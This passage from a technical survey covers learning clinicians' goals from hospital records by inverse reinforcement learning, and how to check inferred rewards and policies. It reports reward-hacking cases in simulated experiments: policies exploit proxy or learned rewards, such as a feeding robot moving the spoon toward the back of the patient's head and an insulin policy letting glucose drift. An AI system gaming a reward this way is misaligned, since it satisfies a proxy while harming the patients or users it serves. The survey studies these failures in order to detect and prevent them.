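Here $J$ is the average reward per step, $\pi_0$ is the base policy, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's for each state-action pair, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The divergence is 999 for the policy that gives everyone the rare drug. The theorem allows the true reward to fall by up to 5.12 under this policy, and it actually falls by 4.995. The divergence is about 1 for the policy that gives everyone the standard drug. The theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.72 under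 this policy, and the actual improvement is 1.005.

The theorem suggests maximising the inferred reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{1-c^2}$. In the clinic $\lambda$ is 0.31. The best policy under this penalty gives the standard drug to 98.4% of patients and the rare one to 1.6%, and its average true reward is 0.90. That is about twice the best average achievable by adjusting $\beta$, which corresponds to penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it does less to stop a policy from concentrating on something very rare.

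The weak point is $c$, because nobody can compute it without the true reward. An analyst who assumed a correlation of 0.99 would give the rare drug to about 6% of patients and get a true reward of 0.63, while one who assumed 0.999 would give it to everyone.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the objective in five simulated settings. The one closest to medicine concerns insulin for type 1 diabetes, where the true reward measures patients' health and the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. In thousands of points, the base policy scored −72.6, and a policy trained on the proxy without a penalty scored −599.0. Penalising the chi-squared divergence of the action probabilities gave −74.8, slightly worse than the base policy. Penalising the divergence of the occupancy measures gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward.

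The gap between the two penalties arises because small changes in actions add up over time. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's action probabilities, but over many steps the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Many offline methods use behaviour cloning terms or per-state penalties, which restrict action probabilities and so may not penalise such a drift.

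These results depend on a simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues trained each policy by letting it act, and for each kind of penalty they reported the strength that gave the highest true reward. They distinguish their problem, a wrong reward, from the problem in offline reinforcement learning, where the data cover too little. Someone who infers a reward from a fixed dataset has both problems. They also can't observe the new policy's occupancy measure, so they have to compute the penalty from a learned model or from estimated feature expectations.

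Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimize the policy for the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a tighter limit, which in the clinic example raises the guaranteed improvement over the standard drug from 0.72 to 0.89. Across five environments, they report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and they find that accurate estimates of the occupancy measure are crucial. Their derivation also shows that a correlation measured on the base policy's behaviour does not restrict the reward for actions the base policy never takes, so the worst-case reward for those actions can be arbitrarily low. The guarantee therefore covers only policies that stay within the recorded actions, and it cannot help anyone find the better treatment among the ten untried ones.

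### Rewards that pass held-out tests and mislead the optimiser

The clearest controlled experiments on this problem use preferences instead of demonstrations. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) generated trajectories of varying quality on three simulated robot tasks and labelled 52,326 pairs by which trajectory had the higher true reward. They trained a neural network to predict the labels, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

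| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward earned by each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 against 3.4 |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 against 124.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 against 10.3 |

The last column shows that the poor policy earned more learned reward than the good one on every task, so training had not simply failed to optimize that reward.

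In the feeding task, almost every training trajectory approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network therefore rewarded a small signed distance between spoon and mouth, which can keep falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The policy learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement happened to correlate with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the arm learned to fold up and spin.

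Tien and colleagues also found that removing input features with no effect on the true reward helped on the reaching task but not on the feeding task, where the misleading feature did affect the true reward. Random errors in the preferences ruined the policies even though held-out accuracy stayed high. In one comparison, a reward with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. When the network could not observe the food on the spoon, feeding succeeded 4% of the time, whereas a policy that also could not observe the food but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

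That last result is a concern for hospital data, which rarely contain everything a clinician sees. If the data omit the patient's appearance or the family's wishes, the fitted reward will put weight on recorded measurements that correlate with them, and a policy may then change those measurements without helping the patient.

Tien and colleagues added a KL penalty to keep the policy near the training data, but performance got worse. They estimated the penalty with a learned discriminator, which the policy also exploited. Laidlaw and colleagues used a discriminator successfully, so the approach is sound in principle, but the penalty estimate can fail.

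Unlike preference data, expert demonstrations include no bad trajectories, so a reward inferred from them should be at least as prone to error, though this is an inference. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, a 2024 follow-up for fixed data, also treats spurious correlation as the cause of reward confusion.

Newer experiments with demonstrations give more indirect evidence. CLARE's plain baseline, MOMAX, failed in all twelve settings, but nobody separated its reward errors from its other errors. *SR-Reward* (2025) learns a reward from expert demonstrations alone and lowers it for altered states and actions close to the expert's, so that the later learner does not overestimate them. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a different fault in a setting where the true rewards are random, as patients' outcomes are, and the experts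 avoid risk. A variant that matched only the average reward learned cautious policies less well than the full method, which learns the whole distribution of rewards. If an expert avoids a drug because it occasionally kills, a method that fits averages may infer that the expert thinks the drug is slightly worse.

The robot-arm experiments on unlabelled records already suggested that a good policy is weak evidence for its reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2023) reports that offline learners trained on many benchmark datasets often found good policies even when the rewards were zero everywhere or the true rewards were negated. The learners' pessimism kept them close to the data, which contained mostly sensible behaviour. Hospital records also contain mostly sensible behaviour, so the same could happen there. If a policy hardly changes when the analyst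 replaces the inferred reward with zeros, the inferred reward didn't produce it.

### Four sources of failure

When a policy optimised on an inferred reward goes wrong, the cause may be the reward, the dynamics model, the estimated values or an arbitrary choice among equivalent rewards. Each cause needs a different repair.

Reward error occurred in both the clinic and Tien and colleagues' experiments. It typically appears as a large inferred return that comes from a few state-action pairs rare in the dataset, and it persists when the planner or dynamics model changes. Conservative value estimates do not remove it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such estimates do not by themselves make a misspecified reward signal safe, and recommends that evaluations separate the effect of changing the reward from the effect of restricting the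 policy.

Errors in the dynamics model can ruin a policy even when its reward is perfect. In the ward example, the penalties fitted to the clinicians are 11.4 per unwell step and 3.1 per treatment. If a clerk miscoded three of the 12 untreated unwell patients as recovered, the fitted model gives untreated patients a 25% chance of recovery, and the soft-optimal policy treats 26% of unwell patients instead of 80%. A sign of this problem is a gap between the outcomes the model predicts for the actions the policy chooses most often and the outcomes recorded after those actions, or a policy that changes when the analyst refits the model on a different sample of patients.

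*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) shows that finding the policy that best exposes a model's errors is a reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the model's one-step error. Solving it requires the true dynamics, which an analyst with only a fixed dataset doesn't have. The analyst could instead use disagreement between several fitted models as a proxy for the error and train a policy to seek out that disagreement. That policy would give some idea of how misleading the model can be.

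Value overestimation can occur even when both the reward and the dynamics data are right. On some datasets, *TROFI*, the method that learns from ranked trajectories, produced better policies with its learned reward than with the true one. The *TROFI* paper traced this to the offline learner, which estimated values poorly from the true reward and more accurately from the learned one. A learned reward may therefore beat the true one only because it leads to more accurate value estimates. The usual signs of overestimation are predicted values above the maximum possible total reward and doses at the limit of the permitted range. In the example with eleven treatments, no treatment earned more than 1 per step, so at a discount of 0.9 the true value could not exceed 10, and a predicted value of 15.9 was impossible.

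Shaping ambiguity does no harm while the transition probabilities stay the same. Karwowski and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards as an angle, after a projection that depends on those probabilities. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, as shaped versions of one reward do in the ward where the analyst fitted them. When the patients became frailer in the earlier example, the transition probabilities changed, and the ward's anchored and shifted rewards gave opposite predictions.

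The two rewards can lead to different treatment even if the ward does not change. The analyst fitted both with a discount of 0.5, but might well plan with a larger one to give more weight to patients' later health. With a discount of 0.9, the soft-optimal policy treats 57% of unwell patients under the anchored reward and 93% under the shifted one, although both match the clinicians exactly at 0.5. The policies differ because the shaping term contains the old discount, just as it contains the old transition probabilities. The analyst cannot detect this failure from the fit, the model's predictions or the size of the values, only by repeating the planning with another reward that fits the record equally well and getting different treatment.

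## Checking the reward and the policy without a trial

Replanning with another reward that fits equally well reveals shaping ambiguity, but it doesn't show which reward is closer to the clinicians' goals or whether either policy would help patients. The checks below use recorded data to address those questions. They start with those that take the least work, because a reward that fails them needs no further testing.

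### Likelihood of held-out decisions

Before fitting, the analyst sets aside perhaps a fifth of the patients. The split should be by patient rather than by decision, because decisions within one stay resemble each other. After fitting, the analyst computes the soft-optimal policy for the learned reward and averages the log-probability that policy assigns to the held-out decisions.

In the ward, a clone with the right treatment rates scores −0.34 per decision and a coin toss scores −0.69. The policy from the reward guessed in the first section, which valued only stability, scores −0.72, worse than the coin, because it treats more than half of the stable patients. The clone is the natural benchmark, since any shortfall from it comes from the assumptions in the reward model.

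*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* gives an exact expression for the shortfall when the expert is soft-optimal for some reward with parameters $\theta^*$:

$$L(\theta^*)-L(\theta)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\big].$$

The right-hand side compares two policies and contains no reward, so the anchored reward, the shifted reward, $\log\pi$ itself and every other shaped version all score −0.34. More held-out patients would not separate them. A good score shows that the reward reproduces the clinicians' decisions under the ward's conditions at the time.

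The average can also hide failures in rare states. Stable patients make up 94% of the ward's weighted time, so a policy that treated half of the unwell patients instead of 80% would lower the average by only 0.01 per decision. Comparing predicted and actual treatment rates within each severity group would reveal the error.

### Distances that ignore shaping

To compare two rewards directly, the analyst needs a distance that treats shaped versions as the same reward. The best-known one is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first converts each reward into a canonical form:

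$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here the analyst chooses a distribution for the random states $S$ and $S'$ and another for the random action $A$. If shaping adds $\Phi(s)-\gamma\Phi(s')$ to the reward, the first expected term adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$, the second subtracts $\Phi(s)$, and the remaining averages of $\Phi$ cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen coverage distribution of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

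$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

The measured distance between an inferred reward and the true one can depend heavily on the coverage distribution. In the previous section's clinic, the inferred reward was wrong only about a harmful drug that 0.1% of patients received. Its distance from the true reward is 0.16 when the three choices are weighted by how often they were recorded, and 0.94 when they count equally. Someone who plans to optimise a policy on the reward should give weight to actions the policy might take, as well as those the clinicians took.

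Correlation also ignores scale. EPIC puts the ward's anchored reward at distance 0 from a reward twice as large, but the soft-optimal policy for the doubled reward treats 94% of unwell patients and 1% of stable ones. The held-out likelihood would detect this difference.

EPIC's canonical form averages over all combinations of state, action and next state, including impossible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. Its distance, DARD, draws next states from a transition model, which keeps the comparison closer to transitions that can happen. With a fixed dataset, the analyst has to estimate that model too.

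Impossible transitions can also make opposite rewards look alike. A reward of 1 for each step in the stable state and its negation are at distance 1. Adding 10 to both for a treated stable patient who becomes unwell, which never happens in the ward, changes no policy's return, but it lowers the distance to 0.08 when all combinations are weighted equally. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's kind is sound, so a small distance does not guarantee a small regret. The paper's own family of distances bounds the worst-case regret from above and below. The versions that track regret most closely subtract the long-run values of a fixed policy, which takes much more computation and again requires the dynamics.

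With equal weights, the EPIC distance between the ward's anchored and shifted rewards is 0.52, because each is a table over states and actions with the old transition probabilities built in. The STARC distance is 0, because the two tables are identical after the value adjustment. The rewards are therefore interchangeable for planning in the existing ward, but the EPIC distance is a reason for caution in wards with other transition probabilities.

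EPIC also becomes less reliable when the sample is missing transitions. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) tested the effect of missing transitions on eight states, with 1,000 rewards that differed only by random shaping. EPIC should have given one transition the same canonical reward every time. The standard deviation of that canonical reward was 0 when the sample contained every transition, 2.84 when a third were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing, although the reward before shaping was 1. The paper's alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds terms that use the observed transitions, and it varied less.

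All these distances compare two rewards, and papers that report them usually take one from a simulator, where the true reward is known. An analyst of hospital records has no true reward to compare against, but can still use the distances to compare candidates, for instance to check whether rewards fitted to data from two hospitals agree. Nyanhongo and colleagues used distances between inferred rewards to identify agents, and found that rewards from the same agent were closer together than rewards from different agents.

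### Testing a candidate against the feasible set

PIRLO, the pessimistic algorithm from the section on what can be learned from the record, sorts candidate rewards into those that pass, those that fail and those that cannot be classified from the data. Lazzati and colleagues call this a sanity check.

The ward variant in which clinicians treat every unwell patient and no stable one can produce all three verdicts. Take the candidate from that section, which gives 1 for each stable step and −0.2 for each treatment. Treating an unwell patient is then optimal if an untreated one has less than a 23% chance of recovering. If the diverse data contain 12 untreated unwell patients and none recovered, a standard 95% limit puts that chance below 22%, and the candidate passes. With 11 such patients the limit is 24%, and the verdict is "undecided". If each treatment costs 0.5 instead, waiting is better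 even when untreated patients never recover, so the candidate fails. (PIRLO's own margins are wider, and they also allow for errors in the estimated effect of treatment.)

Lazzati and colleagues tried the check on ten people who drove in a highway simulator with three lanes. They reduced 25 measurements to five discrete ones, which gave 80 states, and pooled all ten drivers as the diverse data. They then tested three rewards against each driver:

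| Candidate reward | Passes | Undecided | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the driver's own actions | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalties for an occupied right lane, a car in front and changing lane | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The same with the signs reversed | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The reward that always passed is a list of actions to copy, and it passed only after the researchers removed some troublesome entries from the diverse data. The plausible reward never passed. Failing is therefore more informative than passing, and the check is best at eliminating bad candidates, such as the reversed reward. Even a failure must be interpreted carefully, because reducing the measurements to a modest number of states made the drivers look less consistent than they were, and the theory does not account for this. Clinicians' records would need the same reduction.

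### Refitting on resampled patients and other sites

The next check is to repeat the whole fit a few hundred times on patients drawn at random, with replacement, from the old set. In the ward's 1,000 entries, 12 of the 60 unwell patients went untreated. A 95% interval for that rate runs from about 10% to 30%, so the anchored reward for treating an unwell patient is reliably positive but could be anywhere from 3.2 down to 1.3.

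Resampling cannot reveal an error that every sample shares. If the anchor is wrong, or the database omits something the clinicians saw, all the refits will be wrong in the same way.

Data from another site can reveal such errors. The analyst takes the reward from the first hospital, estimates the transition probabilities at the second, solves the soft Bellman equation there and computes the log-likelihood of the second hospital's decisions under the resulting policy. Unlike likelihood at the original site, this score can distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping. Suppose the second site is the ward with frailer patients and the shifted reward is the true one, so that its clinicians treat 15.4% of stable patients. Over 1,000 decisions with stable patients, the expected log-likelihood is 43 lower under the anchored reward than under the shifted one, and 14 lower under the first hospital's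 clone, so the anchored reward predicts these decisions worse than the clone does.

A reward should beat the cloned policy at the second hospital before anyone claims that it transfers. In simulations by Villin and colleagues, a reward learned in one environment failed this test. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the second hospital may have different goals, staffing or guidelines.

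### Retraining a policy, with wrong rewards as a control

The analyst can also test the reward by training a policy with it. One way is to label a second dataset with the reward, run offline reinforcement learning on it and examine the resulting policy, as Offline ML-IRL did with robots. Another is to train the policy in a simulator, provided the simulator was built without the recorded data, since one fitted to that data would have the same gaps.

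The wrong-reward experiments by Li and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, show how misleading this test can be. The researchers replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents in all, using five offline algorithms on simulated robots that walk, run or handle objects. The table gives scores for one of the algorithms, conservative Q-learning, where 100 means expert performance:

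| Dataset | True reward | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Walker, medium | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 57.2 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

On the first dataset, an agent trained to minimise the true reward did slightly better than one trained to maximise it. A more pessimistic algorithm, ATAC, also did better with wrong rewards. The policy that produced the medium hopper data stayed upright for an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. ATAC's policy stayed upright for 808 steps when trained with the true reward and at least 998 with each of the wrong rewards.

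Li and colleagues attribute these scores to the pessimistic learner's tendency to stay within the recorded data, which they call a survival instinct. The hopper's episodes stop when it falls, so the longest recorded episodes are also the best ones, and a learner can learn not to fall just by staying within the data. Half-cheetah episodes all last equally long, and learners given the wrong rewards mostly imitated the recorded behaviour. The medium-replay data for the hopper and the walker came from many different policies, which gives a learner many ways to stay within the data, and the algorithms generally did worse there without the true reward.

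The result is a particular problem for inverse reinforcement learning when all the data comes from a consistent, optimal expert. A learner that stays within such data does what the expert did, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner needs no useful reward. On the walker and half-cheetah expert datasets, all five algorithms reached expert-level performance with wrong rewards. Retraining on the expert's own data is therefore almost useless as a test of a reward.

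Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, and they turn the results into an estimate of how much the data help:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{J^\star}{\max\{J^\star-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}}.$$

$J^\star$ is the best achievable return, and the other terms are the true returns of the three policies trained on wrong rewards. With a best score of 100, the value is 1.6 in the first row of the table and 1.02 in the second. A value near 1 means wrong rewards can lead to very poor policies, so a good policy is some evidence for its reward. The transfer test in Offline ML-IRL used medium-replay data, on which a control would probably have scored badly, but the paper did not include one.

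These scores somewhat overstate how well the wrong rewards work, because the researchers chose the degree of pessimism for each dataset and reward by running policies in the simulator. In hospital records, the bias can also favor worse outcomes. The sickest patients often have the longest stays, so a learner that prefers long trajectories might prolong illness. How the analyst codes discharge and death could then affect the policy more than the reward does.

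### Estimating the policy's outcomes from the record

The last check, off-policy evaluation, uses data collected under the clinicians' policy, $b$, to estimate how patients would fare under the new policy. The analyst should score the new policy with recorded outcomes, such as survival, that were not used in the fit, because scoring it with the inferred reward would be circular.

**Importance sampling** reweights whole patients. Patient $i$, with total outcome $G_i$, gets a weight for how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ was to make the same decisions:

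$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_iG_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{b(a_t|s_t)}.$$

The estimate is right on average if the analyst knows $b$ and the clinicians sometimes take each action the new policy might take. Its weakness is that each patient's weight is a product over steps, which can become very large. Suppose there are two treatments at each step, the clinicians choose each half the time, and the new policy chooses one of them with probability 0.9. Each time a patient receives that treatment, the weight is multiplied by 1.8, so a patient who receives it at all 20 steps has a weight of about 127,000. Only about one patient in a million will do so, yet such patients make up 12% of the treatment courses the new policy would produce.

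In this example the average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is $1.64^{20}$, or about 20,000. Ten thousand patients therefore provide roughly as much information as half a patient treated under the new policy. With five decisions instead of 20, they would provide as much as about 840 such patients. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes but adds a small bias, and a handful of patients can still determine the estimate.

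Analysts of hospital records nearly always have to estimate $b$, and errors in that estimate also multiply across steps. If an analyst estimates the clinicians' probability as 0.45 instead of 0.5, the weight per step becomes 2 and the 20-step weight exceeds a million.

**Fitted Q-evaluation** avoids weights. It is the repeated regression from the section on classification, with the new policy and the recorded outcomes $r_i$ in the target:

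$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s_i')\,\hat Q(s_i',a').$$

After the regressions converge, the analyst averages $\hat Q$ over the starting states and the new policy's first actions. This estimate varies much less between samples, but it depends on the regression model. If the policy often chooses treatments that are rare in the data, the model has to extrapolate their effects, and the estimate may be wrong even when its confidence interval is narrow.

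**Doubly robust** estimates use the regression as a baseline and the weights to correct it. They work backwards from the end of each stay, with $\hat V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\hat Q(s,a)$:

$$\hat J_t=\hat V(s_t)+\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{b(a_t|s_t)}\big(r_t+\gamma\hat J_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

The estimate is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right. Consider a policy that treats all unwell patients, evaluated by next-day recovery. Of 60 recorded patients, the clinicians treated 48, and 24 of those recovered. If the model wrongly predicts a 30% recovery rate but the analyst has the right probability of treatment, 0.8, the estimate is

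$$0.3+\frac{1}{60}\times\frac{1}{0.8}\times(24-48\times0.3)=0.5,$$

which is the true rate. If the model is right and the assumed probability is wrong, the correction is zero and the estimate is again 0.5. If the model predicts 30% and the assumed probability is 0.6, the estimate is 0.57. Over many steps the weights still multiply, though they now apply only to the model's errors.

An analyst should compute all three and report the effective number of patients, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If that number is tiny, the analyst can't evaluate the policy from the record and can assess only policies closer to the clinicians'.

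The three estimates can agree and all be wrong, because they all assume that the record contains everything that influenced both the clinicians' choices and the outcomes. Suppose that among patients with identical records, half look ill at the bedside. A drug raises survival from 40% to 50% for those who look ill and from 80% to 90% for the rest, and clinicians give it to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. With unlimited data, every method would estimate 58% survival if everyone received the drug and 72% if nobody did. The true figures are 70% and 60%.

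## Preparing hospital records as demonstrations

The drug in the last example looked harmful because clinicians gave it mostly to patients who looked ill, and nobody had recorded how ill they looked. An omission like this can distort an inferred reward even more than it distorts a survival estimate. Other distortions arise earlier, when an analyst turns a hospital database into a file of states, actions and next states.

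Most published work uses MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. The usual conditions are sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and hypotension, or low blood pressure. Doctors treat both with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

Lee and colleagues tested their successor-feature network on hospital records. Later studies that looked for clinicians' goals include *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020), *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), and *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024). *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun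 and Tang, 2025) takes the reward as given, but its comparison of data preparations also applies to inverse reinforcement learning.

| Study | Patients or stays | State | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 17,898, sepsis | 46 features, including fluids and ventilation | 5 vasopressor levels |
| Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez | 16,502, hypotension care | 18 measurements, a flag for each new reading, 11 fixed characteristics | Vasopressor and fluid doses |
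| Jeong and colleagues | 9,306, sepsis | 42 features | 25 dose combinations |
| Bovenzi and colleagues | 6,224, sepsis; 4,488, hypotension | 200 clusters of similar readings | 5 treatment types; 4 treatment types |
| Sun and Tang | 18,377, sepsis | 128 numbers that summarise the history | 25 dose combinations |

### Choosing the patients

Bovenzi and colleagues selected patients by diagnosis code. Hospitals assign these codes after discharge, so the cohort includes hours in which nobody yet suspected sepsis. If clinicians gave no vasopressors in those hours, it will look from a fitted reward as if they tolerated untreated sepsis. The other sepsis studies used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which combine infection with organ failure and give a presumed time of onset. Researchers can use that time to drop the earlier hours, but Jeong and colleagues started their records up to 24 hours before onset,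 and Sun and Tang up to 28.

Narrowing the cohort makes it more plausible that a single reward fits all the demonstrations. Jeong and colleagues kept only patients first admitted to the medical intensive care unit, because sepsis after surgery can have different causes and call for different treatment.

Excluding short stays also affects the reward. Jeong and colleagues dropped stays under 12 hours, and Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez dropped patients with less than 6 hours of data. These cutoffs remove patients who die soon after arrival, including cases in which clinicians accept the worst side effects for a small chance of survival. The fitted reward will probably understate clinicians' willingness to accept side effects. Patients who move to comfort care also distort the reward, because clinicians then deliberately withhold treatment from the sickest people. An analyst should end those trajectories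 when the goal of care changes.

### Choosing the time step

Sun and Tang list 13 sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour time steps, and trace this convention to the AI Clinician, a 2018 system. Jeong and colleagues used one-hour steps, and Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used 30-minute steps.

Long time steps can make a treatment appear to cause the condition it was meant to treat. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is normal at 9:00 and low at 13:00, and a doctor starts a vasopressor at 13:10. The records are divided into four-hour windows starting at 8:00 and 12:00. The usual convention pairs each window's treatment with the previous window's measurements, so that the state contains nothing measured after the treatment began. The resulting entry shows a doctor giving a vasopressor to a patient with normal blood pressure, followed by low blood pressure. A reward fitted to many such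 entries has to account for doctors apparently treating healthy patients and making them worse.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured this in MIMIC patients on insulin infusions. Grouping data into windows reversed the apparent order for over 70% of paired glucose readings and insulin adjustments, and the problem grew with the width of the window. They recommend keeping the natural intervals between decisions. For reward inference, that means discounting by the elapsed time $\tau$:

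$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}V(s')\big].$$

In experiments on simulated diabetes patients, policies trained on four-hour windows did worse than the policy that had produced the data, while policies trained on the natural intervals with two offline learners did better. The simulator drew the intervals at random, whereas real clinicians return sooner to patients who worry them. The experiments also used known rewards, so they don't measure how much natural intervals improve an inferred reward.

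An analyst who compares rewards fitted at different step sizes should adjust the discount per step to keep the discount per hour constant. Otherwise, part of any difference between the rewards would come from the discount. Sun and Tang used 0.99 per step at every step size when learning policies, so an outcome 80 hours away counted for 45% of its value with one-hour steps and 90% with eight-hour steps.

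### Choosing the state and filling its gaps

Lee and colleagues put fluids in the state and made vasopressors the only action. A doctor who responds to low blood pressure with fluids alone then appears to have done nothing, which raises the inferred reward for inaction. Making fluids part of the action avoids this but needs more data to cover the combinations of fluids and vasopressors.

Even a few measurement errors can matter, because a reward can take extreme values in states that hardly ever occur. Bovenzi and colleagues found that their method tended to focus on "unreasonable states" unless they removed outliers and clusters with fewer than ten members. Some errors probably remained after this filtering, since the respiratory rate in the 25 hypotension clusters with the lowest rewards averaged 38 breaths per minute with a standard deviation of 56.

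Most measurements are missing at most times, and each way of filling the gaps makes a claim about what the clinician knew:

- **Carrying the last value forward** assumes that the clinician still relied on it. Both Bovenzi and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues did this.
- **Interpolation**, which Jeong and colleagues also used, draws a line to the next reading. The state at 10:00 then depends on a reading from 12:00, so clinicians can appear to anticipate a deterioration that they couldn't have known about.
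- **A normal value before the first reading**, the choice of Bovenzi and colleagues, assumes that an untested patient is healthy.

The last assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 new arrivals are in shock, and doctors start vasopressors for 16 of them before the first blood test comes back. The file then lists all 100 patients with normal blood results, 16 of whom received vasopressors. The fitted reward will only mildly penalize giving these drugs to healthy people.

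Doctors also order tests because they are worried, so the existence of a reading is informative whatever its value. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez added flags that show whether a measurement was new in the last 30 minutes. It seems best to include such flags in the state but leave them out of the reward. They then affect the predicted choices only through what they imply about the patient's next state, which is how a worried doctor would use them. If the reward depends on the flags, it may reward or penalize testing itself.

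### Grouping doses into actions

Sun and Tang set dose levels using fixed clinical limits, with vasopressor levels starting above 0 and at 0.08, 0.20 and 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Lee et al. and Jeong et al. instead divided the non-zero doses into quartiles. This makes the four levels equally common, so a preference for one level can appear only as a difference between patients.

The number of levels also changes the reward. In the ward, clinicians treat 80% of unwell patients, and with waiting as the anchor the reward for treating them is 2.07. Suppose the analyst splits treatment into four doses with the same effect, each given to 20% of unwell patients. Each dose is now as common as waiting, and its reward is only 0.68, although the clinicians' behaviour has not changed. The reward falls by $\log 4$ because the soft-optimal model treats each new label as another option that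 the clinicians might have picked at random. Rewards from studies with different numbers of actions are therefore not comparable.

Pooling drugs also assumes that clinicians treat them as interchangeable. Jeong and colleagues converted vasopressors to norepinephrine equivalents, dividing phenylephrine doses by 10 and multiplying vasopressin doses by 2.5. A reward for the combined dose can't show that a doctor prefers one drug to another. Lee and colleagues suspected that their dose groups did not match the ones clinicians use, which might explain some of their prediction errors.

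### What clinicians saw and the record omits

An unrecorded bedside impression is an example of hidden confounding, which *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) defines through a context that affects both decisions and outcomes but is missing from the dataset. Suppose again that half of the patients with identical records look ill, this time with different survival rates. Clinicians care only about survival, with a reward of 10 for a patient who survives, and each patient needs one decision. The soft-optimal rule is then

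$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{treat})}{\pi(\text{wait})}=10\times(\text{survival if treated}-\text{survival if not}).$$

| | Share treated | Survival if treated | Survival if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ill | 88% | 60% | 40% |
| Does not look ill | 38% | 90% | 95% |
| What the record contains | 63% | 69% | 86% |

In the record, treatment appears to lower survival by 17 percentage points, yet clinicians choose it for most patients. Solving the same equation with the recorded figures gives a reward for survival of $0.53/(-0.17)$, or about −3.1, which makes clinicians appear to prefer that their patients die. The model fits the data perfectly, and adding more patients would not change the estimate.

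A negative reward for survival is easy to notice, but with weaker confounding the reward would have the right sign and the wrong size. Suppose the analyst adds to the state a nurse's note that matches the bedside impression for nine patients in ten. The best single reward for survival is then 4.4, less than half the true value. The analyst can now detect the problem from the fit, because the model predicts treatment for 51% of the patients whom the note describes as ill, while clinicians treated 83%.

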